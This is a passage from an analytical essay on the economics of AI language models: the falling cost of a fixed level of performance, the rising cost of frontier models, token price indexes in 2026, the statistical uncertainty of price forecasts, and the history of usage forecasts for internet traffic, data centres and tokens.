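The measured fall also depends on whether models are weighted by usage. Zhu had data on how many tokens customers bought in 2025 from 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. An unweighted hedonic index of their prices fell by 1.94 a year in logs, or about sevenfold. When each model was weighted by its share of tokens, the index fell by 3.07, or about 22-fold. The sample is small and comes from one marketplace, but it suggests that an unweighted index of list prices could greatly understate the fall for heavily used models.

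### The cost of running the best model

Always using the best model, however, has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and wrote more tokens per answer. In an extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. According to the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, spending more on a reasoning model makes it more accurate, while the cost of reaching any given accuracy keeps falling.

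Suppose a task costs $1 today with the best model. At the slower of Gundlach and colleagues' rates for each trend, the same performance would cost 4 cents in two years, while running the best model available then would cost $9.

The two prices can diverge within a single product launch. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matches Fable 5 on aggregated benchmarks* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 led an index of benchmarks in July 2026 with 60 points, at $2.75 per task. OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at $1.04, and the smaller Terra scored 55 at $0.55. Sol cut the cost per task by 62% for customers satisfied with 59 points, while those who insisted on 60 still paid $2.75.

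The rise of 3-fold to 18-fold may not continue, because part of it may have been a one-time jump. Gundlach and colleagues' data start in April 2024 and cover the arrival that September of reasoning models, which greatly increased the number of tokens per answer.

### Ord and Denain on whether the cost persists

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the high cost of running advanced models will persist. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems correctly. As Denain summarises the argument, this training helps mainly by teaching models to use longer answers well, which makes each use more expensive. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it has to pay for inference on every answer.

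Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. His evidence is a pair of OpenAI charts showing how o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored on competition mathematics. Using 100 times as much computation to answer the questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half the first, so if each tenfold increase in training computation adds the same number of percentage points, matching the first gain would take about 10,000 times as much.

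Denain agrees that new capabilities are expensive at first but doubts that they stay expensive. He estimates that the cost of a given capability falls "very roughly" 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Costs fall because companies train smaller models to imitate larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and chips improve. If an AI system could first do a difficult software task for $50,000, the faster rate would cut the cost to $500 in two years, and the slower one to $2,000. Ord had compared the costs of models that were the best available at launch, so his data could not show how much the cost of an older capability fell. On the returns to training, Denain objects that OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the computation axis, and that training methods have probably improved since.

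Denain and Ord are partly describing different customers. Denain's reply is convincing for someone whose task stays the same, but Ord's point holds for someone whose demands rise with the state of the art. Denain also mentions two weaknesses in his case: models below a certain size may be unable to do complex work, and small models trained to imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. His $50,000 example is a long practical task, whereas the evidence for a 5-fold to 10-fold fall comes mostly from short test questions.

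Ord's larger claim is that progress now depends on spending more per answer. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast benchmark scores improved, with and without holding the cost of running the benchmark constant. On GPQA Diamond, progress was only about half as fast at constant cost, which supports Ord. Rising costs accounted for much less of the improvement on the mathematics and programming benchmarks. They suggest this may be because reinforcement learning helped most in those two fields without directly making each answer more expensive, whereas Ord's argument assumes nearly the opposite.

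## Can token prices be forecast from their trend?

A given level of AI performance will very probably keep getting cheaper, but a few years of data are not enough to predict by how much. The best-known estimate, a tenfold fall each year, has been about right on average for the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, but it would have been a bad forecast of the average price businesses pay per token. One index of that price roughly doubled in the first half of 2026 and then fell by more than half.

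### Tenfold a year

Appenzeller (2024), writing for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated in *Welcome to LLMflation* that the price per token for a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. He measured performance by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. He averaged input and output prices and considered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. For a score of 42, the price fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021, when only GPT-3 reached that score, to $0.06 three years later. For a score of 83, it had fallen about 62-fold since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or roughly 12-fold a year.

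Appenzeller thought this rate might slow, because some of its causes looked limited. For example, storing a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 gives at least a fourfold gain, but leaves few bits to remove. Competition between companies that host open models had also reduced profit margins, which can't keep shrinking for long.

Others have repeated Appenzeller's rate without the caution. A reading list in eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026) recommends his article for showing that AI of equivalent quality gets ten times cheaper per year. Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* claims that the rate has held for four years, but its example, like Appenzeller's, ends in late 2024.

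At the GPT-3 level, the fall seems to have slowed sharply soon after Appenzeller wrote. Epoch AI used nearly the same MMLU threshold, and the cheapest model in its data cost $0.07 per million tokens in October 2024. Its data showed nothing cheaper by February 2025. A tenfold annual fall would have brought Appenzeller's $0.06 down to about $0.0025 by April 2026. That month, businesses tracked by Ramp, a US company that manages corporate spending, paid $0.07 per million tokens for GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Ramp wasn't looking for the lowest price available, so a cheaper model may well have existed. But sellers may have little reason to offer a model as weak as GPT-3 at any price.

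The price of GPT-4-level performance fell faster than tenfold a year. The cheapest model in Epoch AI's data that matched GPT-4 on MMLU cost $2.19 in May 2024 and $0.18 in February 2025, a 12-fold drop in under nine months. Later price studies have mostly used harder tests, so Appenzeller's measure is difficult to follow much further.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2025). Because he referred to the cost of use, his figure is best compared with studies that count the tokens each model needs. Gundlach and colleagues found that this cost fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and Emberson and Roodman found a 13-fold fall, so tenfold is a fair summary.

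But much of their data comes from before February 2025, so it isn't a proper test of a forecast made then. The cost of matching OpenAI's o3 did fall 725-fold after that date, whereas a tenfold annual rate would have produced at most a 32-fold fall in that time. But o3 was Emberson and Roodman's most striking example, and they found that costs fell only 4.7-fold a year on average once a capability was two years old. Altman's rate is therefore probably too slow for new capabilities and too fast for old ones.

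Altman's example doesn't match the rate he gave. He wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, which works out to 43-fold a year over those 16 months. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at $37.50 and GPT-4o at $7.50, only a fivefold fall. He may have been thinking of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that cost $0.26, or 1/144 of GPT-4's price.

Epoch AI's warning in March 2025 that the fastest price falls might not persist has held up well. The fastest it found was 900-fold a year, for models that matched GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. If that rate had continued from December 2024 until April 2026, a trillion tokens would have cost about $14. Ramp's customers paid $70,000 per trillion tokens for GPT-5-nano. A cheaper model that met that standard could have existed, but surely not one 5,000 times cheaper.

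### Two forecasts from Gartner

*Performing Inference on an LLM With 1 Trillion Parameters* (2026), by the research and advisory firm Gartner, forecasts that running a model with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than it did in 2025. It is too early to check this forecast. A 90% fall over five years is 37% a year, the same rate that Moore forecast in 1965 for the cost of chip components.

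This is far slower than tenfold a year, but Gartner keeps the size of the model constant, which leaves out the savings from getting the same performance out of a smaller model. It also forecasts providers' costs of running the model rather than the prices customers pay, and it expects providers to keep some of the savings.

Gartner's cost forecast looks cautious. If AI chips keep improving at Epoch AI's estimate of 49% more performance per dollar each year, better chips alone would cut the cost by 86% in five years. To meet the forecast, software, model design and fuller use of the chips would then have to cut the remaining cost by only 27%. But Epoch AI's estimate comes from a short record, and many providers will still be using older chips in 2030. Costs are considerably higher in Gartner's scenarios for a mix of old and new chips than in those for only the newest chips.

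The forecast may be hard to score in 2030 because companies rarely publish what it costs to run their models. The closest public evidence would probably be the prices that competing hosts charge for an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters.

Readers have already mistaken Gartner's forecast for a price forecast. In *Counting The Cost Of AI Inference*, Morgan (2026) applied Gartner's rate of decline to an estimate from the research firm IDC that a million tokens cost under 10 cents, and arrived at about a penny by 2030. If that price turns out to be wrong, it won't be evidence against Gartner's forecast.

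In August, Gartner made a second forecast that seems to conflict with the first. *AI Inference Costs Per Agentic Workflow Will Increase More Than Fivefold* (2026) covers the period through 2028 and concerns agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. Both forecasts could be right. If the cost per token fell 37% a year for two years, a workflow would need about 13 times as many tokens to cost five times as much. The second forecast will be even harder to score, since a typical workflow in 2028 may do much more than one does now.

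### Prices in 2026

In spring 2026, several developers charged more for new models than for the ones they replaced. The technology vendor Everpure reports that GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, double the price of GPT-5.4. Anthropic kept Opus 4.7 at the list price of Opus 4.6, but the new model split the same text into up to 35% more tokens. A customer could therefore pay up to 35% more to process the same document, and an index of prices per token would not show the increase.

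The Straits Times' *After the AI binge, companies balk at soaring bills* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the increases: AI companies had sold their services cheaply to attract customers and now needed to make money, and chips and data centres were in short supply. If the first explanation is right, investors' subsidies caused part of the earlier fall in prices, and forecasters should not have expected that part to continue.

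OpenAI then cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% from 30 July, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output (Tunguz, *There's not enough AI*). Anthropic announced price cuts in August (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). These cuts were a change from most of the period Zhu studied, when developers rarely changed a model's list price after launch.

Two indexes track what customers actually pay. Silicon Data, a market-data company, publishes a daily average price per million tokens, weighted by usage. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported that by 22 October this average had fallen 54% from its late-May peak of $2.07, which puts it at about $0.95. Ramp's index, based on its customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic models, had fallen 48% from a late-February peak of $1.22, to about $0.63.

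Despite its name, Silicon Data's LLM Token Expenditure Index measures the average price per token, which roughly doubled after late 2025. Slok (2026), in *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills*, described the index as total spending on language models and treated the increase as evidence that cheaper tokens had led to bigger bills.

The index only started in December, according to Okoone's *AI token spending has fallen 20% from its may peak*. If it had roughly doubled by early June, it must have started near $1, so by October it had lost the whole gain. Someone who extended the rise from the May peak would have forecast about $3.70 for October, nearly four times the actual price. Extending the later fall, a decline of about 85% a year, would be no safer.

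Ramp's *The cost of AI is decreasing* reports that the average price fell from $10 per million tokens to $2.50 in the year to March 2025. Had the price kept falling at that rate, it would have reached about 27 cents by 22 October 2026, less than half the 63 cents on Ramp's index. This is only a rough test, because Ramp may not have calculated the earlier averages in the same way. The reported peak of the index has also changed. In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put it at $1.15 in March, rather than $1.22 in late February.

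### Why an average can fall when prices don't

The average price per token depends on which tokens people buy. Ramp reported that the share of its customers' tokens from frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in September. Some companies had made cheaper models the default for their employees. Suppose frontier tokens cost $1.20 per million and the rest cost $0.40. This shift would lower the average from $0.82 to $0.76, about 8%, even if every price stayed the same.

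Customers can also lower the average price they pay by switching suppliers. In early September, Ramp's customers paid an average of 48 cents per million tokens for OpenAI's models and 90 cents for Anthropic's, according to Roytburg. If a tenth of all tokens moved from Anthropic to OpenAI at those prices, the average would fall by about 4 cents.

Caching has a larger effect. An agent usually resends the model everything that has happened so far at each new step. The provider can save its earlier processing of that text and charge much less for the repeated tokens, which are called cached input. Chris Clark, a co-founder of the AI marketplace OpenRouter, told Phillips that this was helping to lower average prices.

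Here is an invented example with constant prices of $5 per million tokens for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $30 for output:

| | Chat request | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| New input tokens | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Cached input tokens | 0 | 108,000 |
| Output tokens | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Total cost | $0.045 | $0.189 |
| Average price per million tokens | $11.25 | $1.58 |

When a customer moves from chat requests to agent tasks, their average price per token falls 86%, but each job costs about four times as much. The cached rate saves money for customers who were already running agents and paying full price for repeated text. Once the discount exists, though, a rising share of cached tokens lowers the average price without making any particular job cheaper.

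A token price index can depend as much on its weights as on the prices in it. The Grid's *Basket Unit Cost* (2026) tracks the list prices of popular models on OpenRouter, weighted by how much customers spend on each, and assumes that a quarter of tokens are output. On 22 October it was $5.11 per million tokens, up 8.9% in a week, while Silicon Data's index was below $1. The Grid also estimated that customers spent $32 million that day on 28.1 trillion tokens, or $1.14 per million. If the two totals cover the same models, weighting by spending instead of by tokens makes the average about 4.5 times higher.

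Some of the fall in these averages probably reflects lower prices at constant quality. Tunguz gives an example in *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Harvey trained the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 further on legal work and tested it on 100 tasks. It passed 15% of them for $84, while Anthropic's Opus passed 14% for $954. A customer who switched because of that result would pay about a tenth as much for similar work. Another customer might accept worse answers from a cheaper model, and both switches would lower the average in the same way.

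People who follow the indexes disagree about how much open models matter. Steve Hou of Silicon Data told Phillips that customers were moving from frontier models to open ones. Ramp found that only 3.6% of the businesses on its platform used open models. Its index covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, yet it still fell by nearly half. Open models could have lowered that index indirectly by forcing the two companies to compete on price.

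### Chip rents went the other way

AI chip rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). Records of chip rents also have a fairly short history. In May 2025, Silicon Data (2025) introduced what it called the first daily index of rental prices for Nvidia's H100 chips. The index uses prices from many rental platforms and adjusts for differences in how the chips are set up.

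Phillips argues that AI companies' costs already exceed what they can charge and that the gap is growing. The two price trends don't establish this by themselves, because a chip can also process more tokens per hour:

chip cost per token = rent per hour / tokens processed per hour

If chip rent rose 20% and the average token price halved, a provider would need to process 2.4 times as many tokens per hour on each chip to keep the same ratio of price to chip cost. Moving customers to smaller models and caching repeated text could provide much of that increase. Large AI companies also own chips or rent them on long contracts, so the current rental price isn't what they pay for most of their computing power.

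Higher chip rental prices are still a reason to be cautious about extending the token price trend. Token prices fell in the past partly because computing got cheaper, but in 2026 it got more expensive for companies that rent chips at current prices. The polysilicon shortage similarly interrupted the fall in solar panel prices.

### How wide is the range of a four-year forecast?

Farmer and Lafond's error formula gives a rough idea of how uncertain a token price forecast should be. With three past yearly changes (m), an assumed volatility of 0.6 (K) and a four-year horizon (τ):

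error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m) = 0.6² × (4 + 16/3) = 3.36

The standard error is the square root, 1.83, which is a factor of about 6. The forecaster also has to estimate the volatility from the same three changes, so the 95% range extends 4.3 standard errors, or a factor of about 2,700, in each direction.

The table varies one assumption at a time. The bottom row uses the autocorrelation that Farmer and Lafond needed to match the errors in their own data.

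| Assumptions | Standard error | As a factor | 95% range, factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three yearly changes, volatility estimated at 0.6 | 1.83 | 6.3 | 2,700 |
| Volatility known to be 0.6 | 1.83 | 6.3 | 36 |
| 36 monthly changes instead of three yearly ones | 1.83 | 6.3 | 41 |
| 30 yearly changes | 1.28 | 3.6 | 14 |
| Volatility estimated at 0.3 | 0.92 | 2.5 | 52 |
| Autocorrelation of 0.63 | 2.25 | 9.5 | 16,000 |

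The first range is wide mostly because the volatility is unknown. If a forecaster knew it was 0.6, the range would shrink from a factor of 2,700 to a factor of 36 without any more price data. Thirty years of data would shrink it further, to a factor of 14, but no amount of data would eliminate it, because future shocks alone give a standard error of 1.2 over four years.

Monthly data improve the estimate of volatility but not of the trend. The estimated trend depends only on the first and last prices and the time between them, so 36 monthly changes give the same standard error as three yearly ones. The narrower range in the third row assumes that monthly changes are independent and roughly normal, but token prices stay flat for months and then drop when someone releases a cheaper model.

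A volatility of 0.6 is probably too low for fixed-capability prices. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU was $60 on 20 November 2021, $20 a year later, $0.56 the year after that and $0.07 in 2024. In natural logs, the yearly falls are 1.10, 3.58 and 2.08, and their standard deviation, which estimates the volatility, is 1.25. If the years start on 1 December instead, the 2023 price is $0.20 and the standard deviation is 2.0. Among Farmer and Lafond's technologies, those that improved faster tended to have higher volatility, and extending that pattern to a tenfold annual fall gives about 1.8. None of these estimates is reliable, but with a volatility of 1.25, the 95% range for four years ahead would extend a factor of 13 million above and below the central forecast.

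Ranges this wide shouldn't be taken literally. Farmer and Lafond did not test their formula on records with fewer than four yearly changes, and a price can't rise far above what customers will pay. The calculation is mainly a reason not to report a narrow range just because a line fits three years of prices well.

The choice of price measure affects the forecast about as much as the statistics do. Something that costs $1 today will cost a hundredth of a cent in four years if its price falls tenfold a year. At the 40% annual fall that Zhu estimated for the whole market, it will cost 13 cents, about 1,300 times as much. With the first range in the table, the upper limit is 27 cents for the tenfold trend and about $350 for the 40% trend. So a buyer could be fairly confident that the price will fall under the tenfold trend, but under the 40% trend it could rise or fall.

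### Would Wright's law do better?

A forecaster could predict token prices from the cumulative number of tokens processed instead of the date. But that total has grown rapidly while prices have fallen, so it is very hard to tell whether experience lowered prices or they would have fallen anyway.

Lower prices also increase usage, which makes experience look more important than it is. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues' preliminary estimate is that a 1% fall in price increases demand for language models by slightly more than 1% in the short run. If prices fell about fivefold a year (a log rate of 1.6) for reasons unrelated to experience, and each 1% price cut added 1% to demand, then demand that would grow at a log rate of 1.0 at constant prices would instead grow at 2.6. By Nordhaus's argument, the fitted learning exponent would be 1.6/2.6 = 0.62, an apparent learning rate of 35%.

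To separate the two effects, a researcher would regress yearly price changes on yearly growth in the running total, with a constant for the effect of time. The standard error of the learning exponent is then

σ/(s·√m)

where σ is the unexplained yearly variation in price, s is how much the growth rate varies from year to year and m is the number of yearly changes. With σ = 0.6, s = 0.3 and three changes, it is 1.15. The traditional 20% learning rate corresponds to an exponent of 0.32, so the data could not distinguish that from zero. Getting the standard error down to 0.16, half the exponent, would take about 156 years at that level of variation. If growth varied by 1.0 instead of 0.3, it would take only 14.

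Large swings in usage that weren't caused by price changes would therefore help much more than another few years of steady growth. A sudden restriction on chip exports or a long delay to a data centre might provide such a swing, much as military orders did in the Second World War. Researchers could also compare companies. If experience lowers a company's own costs, a company whose usage grows faster than its rivals' for reasons unrelated to price should also see its costs fall faster.

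They would need better data than anyone has published:

- Token counts for each provider and model from the beginning, with new input, cached input and output counted separately. A raw total treats a cached token and an output token as equal amounts of experience, although one costs far more to produce.
- The provider's costs, or prices from a market competitive enough to keep margins steady. Open-weight models come closest, because many companies host the same unchanged model.
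- A record of which improvements carried over from one model to the next. Little carried over between generations of memory chips, and a single running total would hide that.

Economists have started using OpenRouter's records, which cover hundreds of models, to track AI use almost in real time (Michigan Public, *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age*, 2026). But these records include only requests made through OpenRouter, and many large customers buy directly from the developers. The developers have most of the missing usage and cost figures but have commercial reasons to keep them private.

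## How accurate are forecasts of AI usage volume?

Forecasts of how much people will use a digital technology can be much further off than forecasts of its cost. A popular claim about internet traffic in the late 1990s would have been over a thousand times too high within four years. Forecasts of data-centre electricity use were too high at first and later too low. Most forecasts of AI usage are too recent to check, but growth rates have changed a great deal. The number of tokens Google processes each month grew 49-fold in the year to May 2025 and about sevenfold in the following year. More tokens don't always mean more spending. In August and September 2026, American businesses in one large dataset used more tokens but spent almost the same amount on them.

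### Internet traffic

In the late 1990s, telecommunications executives and US officials often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing 12.5-fold a year. K. G. Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, checked this claim in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) by adding up what they could learn about traffic on the main US networks. They later extended their estimates to 2000.

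Monthly internet traffic was an estimated 16 terabytes in December 1994, 1,500 in December 1996 and 20,000 to 35,000 in December 2000. It doubled about every 112 days in 1995 and 1996, when the web was new to most users, then returned to doubling roughly once a year, as it had in the early 1990s. A forecast that assumed traffic would double every 100 days after December 1996 would have predicted 37.5 million terabytes a month by December 2000, which is 1,100 to 1,900 times too high.

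The claim was therefore out of date rather than invented, but telecommunications companies laid far more fibre than they could use for years afterwards. Annual doubling didn't last either, and by 2008 Odlyzko put growth at 50–60% a year.

### Data-centre electricity

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and that half the grid would be powering the digital economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high.

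The US Environmental Protection Agency made a more careful forecast in its 2007 *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency*. It estimated that US data centres used 61 billion kilowatt-hours in 2006, about twice as much as in 2000, and projected more than 100 billion by 2011 if efficiency kept improving at its current pace. That projection was about 50% too high. The Berkeley laboratory's 2016 report estimated that data centres used about 70 billion kilowatt-hours in 2014, just 4% more than in 2010.

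Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates*, found that the world's data centres did 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 but used only 6% more electricity. Electricity per unit of computing must therefore have fallen 84%, or about 20% a year. A forecaster who predicted the growth in computing perfectly, but assumed that electricity use would grow at the same rate, would have forecast about six times the actual electricity use in 2018.

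Processors did more work per watt, and operators ran several customers' programs on one machine instead of leaving many machines mostly idle. Work also moved from small server rooms to large sites that need much less electricity for cooling. Some of these savings happen only once. If cooling and other overheads use as much electricity as the computers, eliminating the overheads halves the total, but no further savings can come from them.

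In 2016, the Berkeley laboratory forecast that US data centres would use 73 billion kilowatt-hours in 2020. According to its 2024 report, they had already used 76 billion in 2018, and they used 176 billion in 2023. Use grew by 18% a year between 2018 and 2023, and servers with AI chips accounted for more than a third of the growth. The laboratory had not anticipated this new source of demand in 2016, whereas earlier forecasters had underestimated efficiency gains. It now projects that data centres will use 325 to 580 billion kilowatt-hours in 2028, which would be growth of 13–27% a year from 2023.

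### What the token counts cover

Google publishes a monthly total of the tokens it processes "across our surfaces". Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) gives 9.7 trillion tokens in May 2024, roughly 480 trillion a year later and over 3,200 trillion in May 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*, the total includes the Gemini models, the platform Google sells to other companies and AI Overviews (the summaries in its search results). Some of it is text that nobody specifically asked for. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that the total mostly reflects computing effort rather than real usage. A model that reasons for longer uses more tokens to answer the same number of questions.

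Google also reports how many tokens pass through its APIs, which let other companies' software use its models. The rate was 7 billion a minute in October 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Sundar Pichai hails Google-parent Alphabet's first $100 billion quarter* (2025), and 19 billion in May 2026. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives about 22 billion in July, and ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026) gives 32 billion in October. The May rate works out to about 840 trillion tokens a month, a quarter of Google's total.

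China's National Data Administration publishes average daily token use for the whole country, across many providers. It was about 100 billion tokens in early 2024, over 30 trillion in June 2025, about 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and over 140 trillion in March 2026.

Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights, reports in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* (2026) that weekly usage on its marketplace rose from about half a trillion tokens in January 2025 to 164 trillion in late September 2026. These figures count only requests made through OpenRouter, which handles a small part of the market. In late 2025 it processed just over 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion, according to a16z, a venture-capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter.

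The latest figures are about 103 trillion tokens a day for Google, 140 trillion for China and 23 trillion for OpenRouter. Adding them would count some tokens twice. When a developer uses Gemini through OpenRouter, the tokens can appear in both OpenRouter's figure and Google's. The three most used models on OpenRouter in June 2026 were Chinese, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*. Walker reports that US-based companies process 44% of the tokens on Chinese-built models, so some of the rest may also be in China's total. Companies also split text into tokens differently, so the same text can produce different counts.

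### Is growth slowing?

The table shows growth in each period as an annual rate. Most of the dates are announcement dates, and rates from periods of two or three months are very rough.

| Count | Period | Start | End | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all services, per month | May 2024 to May 2025 | 9.7 trillion | 480 trillion | 49 |
| | May to July 2025 | 480 trillion | 980 trillion | 72 |
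| | July to October 2025 | 980 trillion | 1,300 trillion | 3.1 |
| | October 2025 to May 2026 | 1,300 trillion | 3,200 trillion | 4.7 |
| Google, APIs, per minute | October 2025 to May 2026 | 7 billion | 19 billion | 5.5 |
| | May to October 2026 | 19 billion | 32 billion | 3.5 |
| China, per day | Early 2024 to June 2025 | 0.1 trillion | 30 trillion | 45 |
| | June to December 2025 | 30 trillion | 100 trillion | 11 |
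| | December 2025 to March 2026 | 100 trillion | 140 trillion | 3.8 |
| OpenRouter, per week | January to December 2025 | 0.5 trillion | 7 trillion | 18 |
| | December 2025 to June 2026 | 7 trillion | 47 trillion | About 35 |
| | June to September 2026 | 47 trillion | 164 trillion | 80 |

Growth has slowed considerably in the Google and Chinese totals but sped up on OpenRouter. OpenRouter started from a much smaller base, and it can grow by attracting developers who used to buy directly from the model companies.

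Agents explain much of the acceleration. They overtook people as the main source of OpenRouter's tokens in February 2026 and now account for about five times as many, according to Inc. Russia (2026). But more than 85% of the agents' tokens are cached text that the model rereads. Without cached tokens, the agents' volume would be smaller than people's total. Anyone who extends OpenRouter's raw count is therefore largely forecasting how often agents will reread the same text.

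### Forecasts of token volume

In *Is Token Consumption Growth Slowing Down?* (autumn 2025), Tunguz correctly concluded from Google's totals for May, July and October that its token growth had slowed over those months. Extending the July-to-October rate to May 2026 gives 2,500 trillion tokens a month, about 21% too low. Extending the May-to-July rate gives about 35,000 trillion, 11 times the actual total. Nobody published either number as a forecast, but the comparison shows how much a forecast would have depended on the months chosen.

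OpenRouter's volume has also stalled several times before rising to new highs. a16z's *Jevons or Bust* pointed to flat periods in April, June, August and September, and argued that a new model soon ended each one. Volume has since risen enormously, so the argument has held up, though a16z had a financial interest in making it.

Goldman Sachs predicted that agents would increase token consumption 24-fold by 2030, NDTV Profit reported in June 2026. That is about 2.2-fold a year over roughly four years. If token use everywhere grew as fast as it did on Google's APIs in the year to October 2026, it would increase 24-fold in about two years. The forecast therefore looks low, although growth would have to slow a lot at some point. Checking the forecast will require a worldwide token count, which nobody publishes.

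Gartner calculated a much larger number, but as a requirement rather than a forecast. According to Futurism, it found that token consumption would have to grow 50,000 to 100,000 times by 2030 for AI companies to earn enough to justify their spending on data centres, assuming a 10% profit margin per token. That would take 15-fold to 18-fold growth every year for four years. Google's token total grew about sevenfold in the year to May 2026.

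### From tokens to dollars

Spending on tokens is the number bought multiplied by their average price, so in logarithms the growth rates add up:

growth in spending = growth in volume + growth in price

Walker reports that the average price on OpenRouter fell from $0.77 per million tokens in January 2025 to $0.14 in late September 2026, while weekly volume grew 328-fold. Weekly spending therefore grew 60-fold, from about $385,000 to $23 million. In natural logs, spending grew by 4.09, the sum of 5.79 from volume and −1.70 from price.

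The changes in volume and price add up to the change in spending only when all three are measured in logs. If volume rises 100% and price falls 50%, adding the percentages gives a 50% rise in spending, but spending doesn't change.

### Flat spending at Ramp's customers

Ramp can see what its business customers pay for tokens. Their token spending rose 42% in July 2026 but only 1.5% over August and September combined, according to UA.News' *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*. Token volumes kept rising in those two months, as Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports, so the average price must have fallen almost enough to offset the growth in volume. Price cuts and a shift to cheaper models lowered the average price, and businesses had also set budgets for employees.

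Spending reached a new peak in October but was only 1.65% higher than in September, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). The average price fell 21% over about the same month. The log changes are 0.016 for spending and −0.236 for price, so the log change in volume must have been 0.252, a 29% increase.

A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have greatly overestimated the growth in business spending on tokens from July to October. The average business's monthly token spending had grown 13-fold in the year to January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026). At that rate, it would have grown 90% from July to October, but it grew about 3%.

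Ramp's figures also have weaknesses. About 1% of firms account for 80% of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, so a few customers can move the total. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian told Phillips that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most. Ramp has also revised its figure for July spending by the top 1% of firms from about $7,400 per employee to $7,976, and later, after adding more AI vendors, to $9,873. Those revisions are far larger than a 1.5% change in spending, although they concern a smaller group. The choice of dates matters too, since UA.News reports that spending rose 8.9% between 23 September and 23 October.

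The slowdown also looks milder over the whole quarter, because spending jumped in July and was still about 44% higher in September than in June. OpenAI said its annualised revenue grew more than 70% in the third quarter, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). That figure covers customers worldwide, including consumers, so it doesn't contradict two months of flat spending among Ramp's customers.

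Ramp's economists also looked for signs of unsupervised agents, which could keep running at weekends. Freedom Bunker reports that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The later share is close to Sunday's share of card purchases (6.5%) and well below the 14.3% that constant use would give. This is compatible with OpenRouter's finding that agents use most of the tokens, since an employee may start an agent on Monday morning and supervise it until the evening. But the low Sunday share is a reason to doubt forecasts that already assume many agents working around the clock.

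### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many more tasks for the engines. Investors now cite this effect, known as the Jevons paradox, to argue that cheaper tokens will raise spending on AI.

People buy more of most things when they get cheaper, but they spend more in total only if the price elasticity of demand is greater than one. If prices halve, an elasticity of 1.1 means volume rises 2.14-fold and spending rises 7%. With an elasticity of 0.78, volume rises only 1.72-fold and spending falls 14%.

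The available estimates are close to the dividing line of one. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run elasticity just above one, which they regard as evidence of limited scope for the paradox. Lisk (2026) finds an average of 0.78 for groups of similar models on OpenRouter. Demand for one product usually responds more to price than demand for the whole market, because customers can switch to a rival, so Lisk's figure suggests an even lower elasticity for tokens in general. But both estimates describe short-run responses, and companies may need years to build products that only cheap tokens make possible.

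A price cut on one model can increase its use partly by drawing customers from competitors. OpenAI discounted two models between 27 July and 14 August 2026, and daily use on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Most of the market share OpenAI gained came from other companies' models. A forecaster who used Luna's response to predict the effect of a market-wide price cut would greatly overestimate it, because the market as a whole has no competitor to draw customers from.

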